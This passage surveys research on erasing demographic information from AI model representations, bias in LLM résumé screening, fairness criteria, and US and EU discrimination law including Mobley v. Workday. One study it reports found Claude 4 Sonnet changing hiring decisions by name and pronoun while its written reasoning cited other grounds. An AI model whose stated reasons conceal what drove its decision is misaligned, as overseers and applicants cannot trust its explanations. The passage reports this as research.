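He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if an attribute is correlated with the task label, no edit can hide it from linear classifiers both in the whole population and among people with the same label without destroying the linear information about the task. In their experiments, all four image encoders tested on photographs of faces still leaked attributes among images with the same label after LEACE. With chest X-rays, a standard probe suggested that LEACE had hidden whether a patient had a chest tube, but a probe that also received the diagnosis could still detect the tube.

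He and colleagues propose equalising the groups' averages within each label while allowing the overall averages to differ. On the X-rays, this restored most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a rougher version of the idea for text, training each round's gender classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

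### Whether less leakage makes decisions fairer

Belrose and colleagues' test on the biographies shows that classifiers can differ in fairness even when the representations they use have the same leakage. LEACE reduced the typical gap in recognition between men and women from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the occupation classifier on the same edited representations, the gap rose to 15.8 points and accuracy to 78.1%.

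This is consistent with the theorem. LEACE makes the average representations of men and women equal across all occupations combined, but the gap is measured between men and women within an occupation, where the averages can still differ.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) had earlier studied stereotypes instead of leakage. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they made word embeddings more or less stereotyped, then used them to train hundreds of models to either work out whom a pronoun referred to or detect hate speech, in English or Spanish. In most conditions, the strength of the stereotypes in the embeddings was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the gaps between groups in the models' performance.

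Part of the reason was a mismatch between the measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with a stereotype measure based on words from the tasks. The correlations were moderate to high on the pronoun task but still close to zero on the hate speech task. Even an embedding with a stereotype score of zero led to a noticeable gap on the pronoun task.

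In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) changed the training biographies for an occupation model in several ways, then measured leakage by testing how easily a probe could recover gender. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognised that occupation for women than for men. They then retrained only the last layer, which makes the decision, and measured the bias again.

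| Training biographies | Ease of recovering gender | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Genders balanced by leaving biographies out | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Genders balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Leaving biographies out greatly reduced the bias but barely affected leakage, and retraining the last layer brought most of the bias back. Orgad and colleagues conclude that high leakage is a warning that a model's fairness may be superficial. Using a probe to check for this is sensible, particularly for a company that shares an encoder with others who will train their own classifiers on it. But low leakage did not guarantee low bias. Removing names and gendered words reduced leakage the most, yet the bias stayed at about 0.7.

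Leakage and bias were more closely related in the second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped reduced both, and about two-thirds of the reduction in bias on the main measure remained after retraining.

Some of these correlations also depend on which texts researchers use to measure leakage. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeats the occupation analysis with the probe applied to a different set of texts, and the correlation between leakage and biased decisions nearly disappears (r² = 0.025). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews this research and notes that internal measures of bias can disagree with one another, and can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anyone who erases an attribute to make decisions fairer therefore has to measure the decisions themselves to know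 whether it worked.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured language models' decisions by giving them real résumés from information technology workers and asking whether to interview the candidate. They varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about fair hiring.

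With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in four open models was about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

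The gaps depended on the prompt in ways that would be hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The largest gap was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single instruction.

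Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted those statements. They also found bias in the same direction when they used a description of Palantir's culture and a job in Texas.

In this test, a college affiliation was enough to produce a racial gap. The résumés were anonymous except for a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

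Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, even where the interview rates clearly differed. Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, again without mentioning either attribute. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her long experience and leadership, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

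### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' representations with a method called *affine concept editing*. They took short artificial descriptions of decisions about people, ran them through a model with different names and identities, and recorded the average representation for each group at every layer. For race and for gender, they computed a direction u from the difference between the two groups' averages, after dividing each number by its standard deviation. They also computed b, the midpoint between the groups' average positions along u. The edit is

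h′ = h − (u_race·h − b_race) u_race − (u_gender·h − b_gender) u_gender

and they applied it to every token at every layer.

If the groups' average positions along u are 8 and 10, plain deletion would move both groups to 0, far from any normal text, while the affine edit would move them to about 9. The difference mattered for Gemma-3, which stopped giving valid answers when Karvonen and Marks set the positions to zero.

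The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 percentage points, and most to below one. It also worked for the college affiliations, even though the directions came from text that stated race or suggested it by a name. This supports the idea that the models had responded to race in the college test. The result is more encouraging than Nguyen and Tan's, whose race subspace made Gemma reject almost everyone when the application appeared as a bulleted list.

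The table shows the unwanted side effects of erasure. The test scores come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school, college and professional subjects, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | Test score before | Test score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
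| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't explain all of them. If an edit moved two groups of equal size to a single rate between their old rates, the overall rate would change by at most half the gap, or about six points for a 12-point gap. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points after the edit, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. With simple prompts, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

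The edit also lacks LEACE's guarantee. Dividing by standard deviations usually means that u isn't parallel to the difference between the groups' averages, so some of that difference can remain. A new linear probe might therefore still recover race from representations that no longer produce a racial gap in interviews.

### Instructing the model or redacting the text

Telling the model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy, and the only one of the three that requires neither access to the model's internals nor changes to the résumé. Karvonen and Marks's results show that such instructions are unreliable, but not that they are useless. Every prompt contained one, and the gaps might have been larger without it. Results from other studies are mixed. In Nguyen and Tan's experiment, telling Gemma not to discriminate made its admissions decisions less equal. In Yan and colleagues' study of film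 recommendations, an instruction worked better than erasure on one measure in Llama.

Redaction removes names, pronouns and other obvious cues from the text, so anyone can check what is gone. It also works with commercial models. But it leaves less obvious cues, which can be enough to keep decisions unequal. Ravfogel and colleagues compared erasure with De-Arteaga and colleagues' redacted biographies, using classifiers based on word embeddings. After redaction, the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified an occupation for women and for men had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in that occupation. After erasure, the correlation was 0.43, even though the biographies still contained every name and pronoun. However, erasure lowered accuracy by about five points, while redaction had barely lowered it.

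Unlike the other two remedies, erasure requires access to the model's representations, which most users of commercial chatbots lack, and examples labeled by race or gender to find the directions. Karvonen and Marks avoided collecting such data about real applicants by using artificial text. Erasure's advantage over redaction is clearest in their college test. Deleting the college from a résumé would remove the cue to race, but also information about the applicant's education that an employer may have good reason to want.

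## Whether decisions should be blind to demographics

An employer that can erase gender from a screening model's representations still has to decide whether to do so. Erasure is meant to make decisions blind to gender, but blind decisions can conflict with both demographic parity and equalized odds.

### Three rules for the same applicants

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screener gives each applicant a high, middle or low score based partly on years of unbroken employment. More of the women have taken career breaks, so a middle score is better evidence of ability in a woman than in a man.

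| Score | Men | Of whom qualified | Women | Of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56 | 48 | 20 | 18 |
| Middle | 24 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Low | 20 | 4 | 56 | 8 |

The employer wants to interview everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. If it is blind to gender, it interviews only the high scorers, because 22 of the 48 middle scorers are qualified. If it considers gender, it also interviews the middle-scoring women, 58% of whom are qualified. With these numbers, considering gender satisfies equality of odds. Demographic parity requires interviewing equal numbers of men and women, so an employer that interviews 56 men must add 12 low-scoring women, about two of whom will be qualified.

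| Rule | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Qualified men and women interviewed | Unqualified men and women interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 56 | 20 | 80% and 45% | 20% and 3% |
| Equality of odds | 56 | 44 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| Demographic parity | 56 | 56 | 80% and 84% | 20% and 37% |

A blind rule leads to 44 mistakes, equalized odds to 40, and demographic parity to about 49. A blind rule could achieve parity here only by interviewing low scorers as often as high scorers, which would make the score useless.

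Equality of odds leaves another inequality in place. Of the people interviewed under that rule, 86% of the men are qualified but only 73% of the women. Chouldechova and Roth cite a theorem that makes this unavoidable except in trivial cases, and Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that an interviewee is qualified = odds before screening × (share of qualified interviewed / share of unqualified interviewed)

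Equality of odds makes the last factor the same for both groups, here 80/20 = 4. The men's odds start at 60 to 40 and end at 6 to 1, while the women's start at 40 to 60 and end at about 2.7 to 1.

### The case for blindness

A man with a middle score could complain that the employer rejected him and interviewed a woman with the same score. One formal version of his complaint is the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. But as Chouldechova and Roth point out, applying this principle requires an agreed measure of similarity. His chance of being qualified is 33% and hers is 58%, so the principle supports his complaint only if the score is the right measure of similarity.

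Companies also defend their products by saying they are blind to demographics. The software company Workday, for example, said that its tools assess applicants' qualifications and ignore protected attributes such as race and age (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). But qualifications can also signal those attributes. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, a college affiliation alone was enough to produce a racial gap.

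Privacy is a separate argument, and it applies to encoding even when no decision changes. Someone who chose not to tell a lender their ethnicity may object to the lender's software inferring it, whether or not they get the loan. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar argument against a proposed exception in European law that would let sensitive data remain in AI systems when removing it would take disproportionate effort. It warns that the change would weaken protection for inferred data as well as for data people have disclosed.

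### The case against blindness

Chouldechova and Roth argue that a blind classifier trained to minimise total errors will fit the majority. In their example, most students hire tutors for a college entrance exam, take it several times and report only their best score, while a minority do none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups, and the classifier makes more mistakes about the minority. A defender of blindness could reply that the classifier should receive the number of attempts instead of the student's group. That would help wherever the data include the relevant difference.

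In medicine, a patient's demographic group can be relevant to diagnosis. Multiple sclerosis is roughly three times as common in American women as in men, so a doctor who ignored sex would discard useful evidence. But a model can give relevant evidence too much weight. In Ahsan and colleagues' experiment, OLMo invented about 16 female patients with the disease for every male patient.

The medical argument is weaker for race, which often stands in for something doctors could measure directly. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race from the standard formula for estimating kidney function. The old formula gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could make their disease look less advanced and delay treatment.

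Understanding a dialect also requires some information about the writer. When the instructions identified the dialect, Sap and colleagues' annotators thought fewer tweets in African-American English could offend someone. An encoder that didn't represent dialect couldn't make that adjustment. Someone who accepts this could still want blind decisions, since a model could use dialect to interpret the words and then discard it before judging the person.

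The strongest argument against blind decisions is that nobody can measure a disparity without knowing who belongs to which group. But an employer can still make blind decisions by keeping group labels for testing and withholding them from the screener, although keeping those records reduces applicants' privacy.

Correcting a disparity requires a further judgement. Chouldechova and Roth note that any loss of accuracy is visible immediately, while the benefit depends on believing that the data reflect a world people shouldn't reproduce. The benefit may also come later, for example if a lower college admission standard encourages more people in a group to prepare.

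### American discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers discrimination in employment by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It allows two main kinds of claim:

- **Disparate treatment** is rejecting someone because of a protected attribute. It concerns use, and normally requires proof of intent. An experiment that found causal use of race inside a screener would be strong evidence about the software, but wouldn't by itself prove that anyone at the company intended it.
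- **Disparate impact** concerns disparity. The applicant has to show that a particular practice causes one. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but loses if it refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less disparity.

Neither claim depends on whether a probe can recover the attribute.

The employer in the example could face legal trouble under either of the first two rules. Under blindness, it interviews women at 36% of the men's rate, far below the four-fifths threshold that regulators have used as a warning sign. But since 1991 Title VII has prohibited using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. If a court treated the screener as an employment test, interviewing middle-scoring women but not middle-scoring men would be unlawful. Changing the score for everybody, for instance by no longer penalising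 career breaks, would be safer.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact cases. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directed them to give such cases low priority, on the grounds that such liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, but they lose an investigator that can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins.

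### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that companies using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. (Morehouse was also one of the two historically Black colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test.)

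One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records an allegation that a second tool can detect an employer's dislike of a protected group and recommend fewer members of that group. If so, the software would be learning from biased decisions. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

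The court rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but has allowed claims of disparate impact. Workday isn't the employer, so Mobley argues that it is liable as the employers' "agent". *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that the court declined to dismiss this theory in July 2024. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. She ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

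On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin let a claim about proxies proceed against Workday under disability law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe one plaintiff's claim that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Judge Lin also allowed claims under Californian law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in California.

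The plaintiffs have had difficulty getting evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report an order of 29 May 2026 on what Workday must hand over:

| Evidence requested | Result |
|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused, because its lawyers selected the data in order to give legal advice |
| Data on applicants to Workday's customers | Refused, because Workday has no right to obtain the data on demand |
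| Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce | Granted, because Workday uses the same tools itself |

The court held that Workday didn't waive the privilege by mentioning its bias tests, so the company can tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the test data from the plaintiffs. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, recommend having lawyers direct such tests for this reason. The plaintiffs can still subpoena Workday's customers, but some customers have responded that the plaintiffs should ask Workday.

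An employer that doesn't record age can make an age disparity harder to prove without reducing it, and this now matters to the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to bring a class action and asked the court to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000.

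Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence because most applications fail with or without the features. In 2024, employers made about 27 million offers through Workday for 356 million applications. A better test would compare success rates by group among all applicants, using the customer data that Workday didn't have to produce.

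The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things. A company may process such data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. This special protection does not cover gender, age or social class.

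The Court of Justice of the European Union considered inferred characteristics in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (case C-184/20, 2022). A Lithuanian ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names, which can reveal the officials' sexual orientation. The Court held that data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information" count as sensitive, according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*.

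This rule comes closest to regulating encoding, because it can apply even if nobody uses the information and no group is worse off. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* advises companies that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, and that they should check whether their software uses proxies or inferences. Taken literally, the rule might cover any résumé with a surname that suggests ethnicity. But the case concerned names that anyone could read. The Court didn't consider a model representation from which only a trained probe could recover someone's ethnicity, or say how accurate the probe would have to be for the rule to apply.

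The GDPR entitles a rejected applicant to a copy of their own data, which should include any estimate of their ethnicity that the company has stored. It doesn't entitle them to a probe of the model or to other applicants' results, which they would need to prove indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as evidence of discrimination.

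### The AI Act and testing for bias

If ethnicity data are sensitive, a company needs legal permission to use them, even to check its own software for bias. The EU's AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes recruitment software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, replaces that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The EU's stated reason is that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest.

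Article 4a addresses disparity, and it permits the processing of sensitive data only when strictly necessary. Three of its conditions affect how useful it will be:

- Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate for the purpose. Karvonen and Marks found their race directions with artificial text, so a company might not need real people's data for erasure. It would still need them to measure a disparity among real applicants.
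- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. If its applicants later change, it may need new data to repeat the test.
- Other parties may not have access to the data, which seems to rule out sharing them with a complainant or an independent researcher.

According to Mondaq, data-protection authorities supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply, but raised concerns about the wider use of sensitive data while the change was still a proposal. They insisted that the change must not weaken the right to data protection.

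The AI Act gives individual complainants little direct access to evidence. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request a system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market, and an applicant could complain to one of these bodies. But the same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk recruitment software, including documentation and checks for bias, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act allows an employer to use ethnicity data to check such software for bias but doesn't require anyone to do so.
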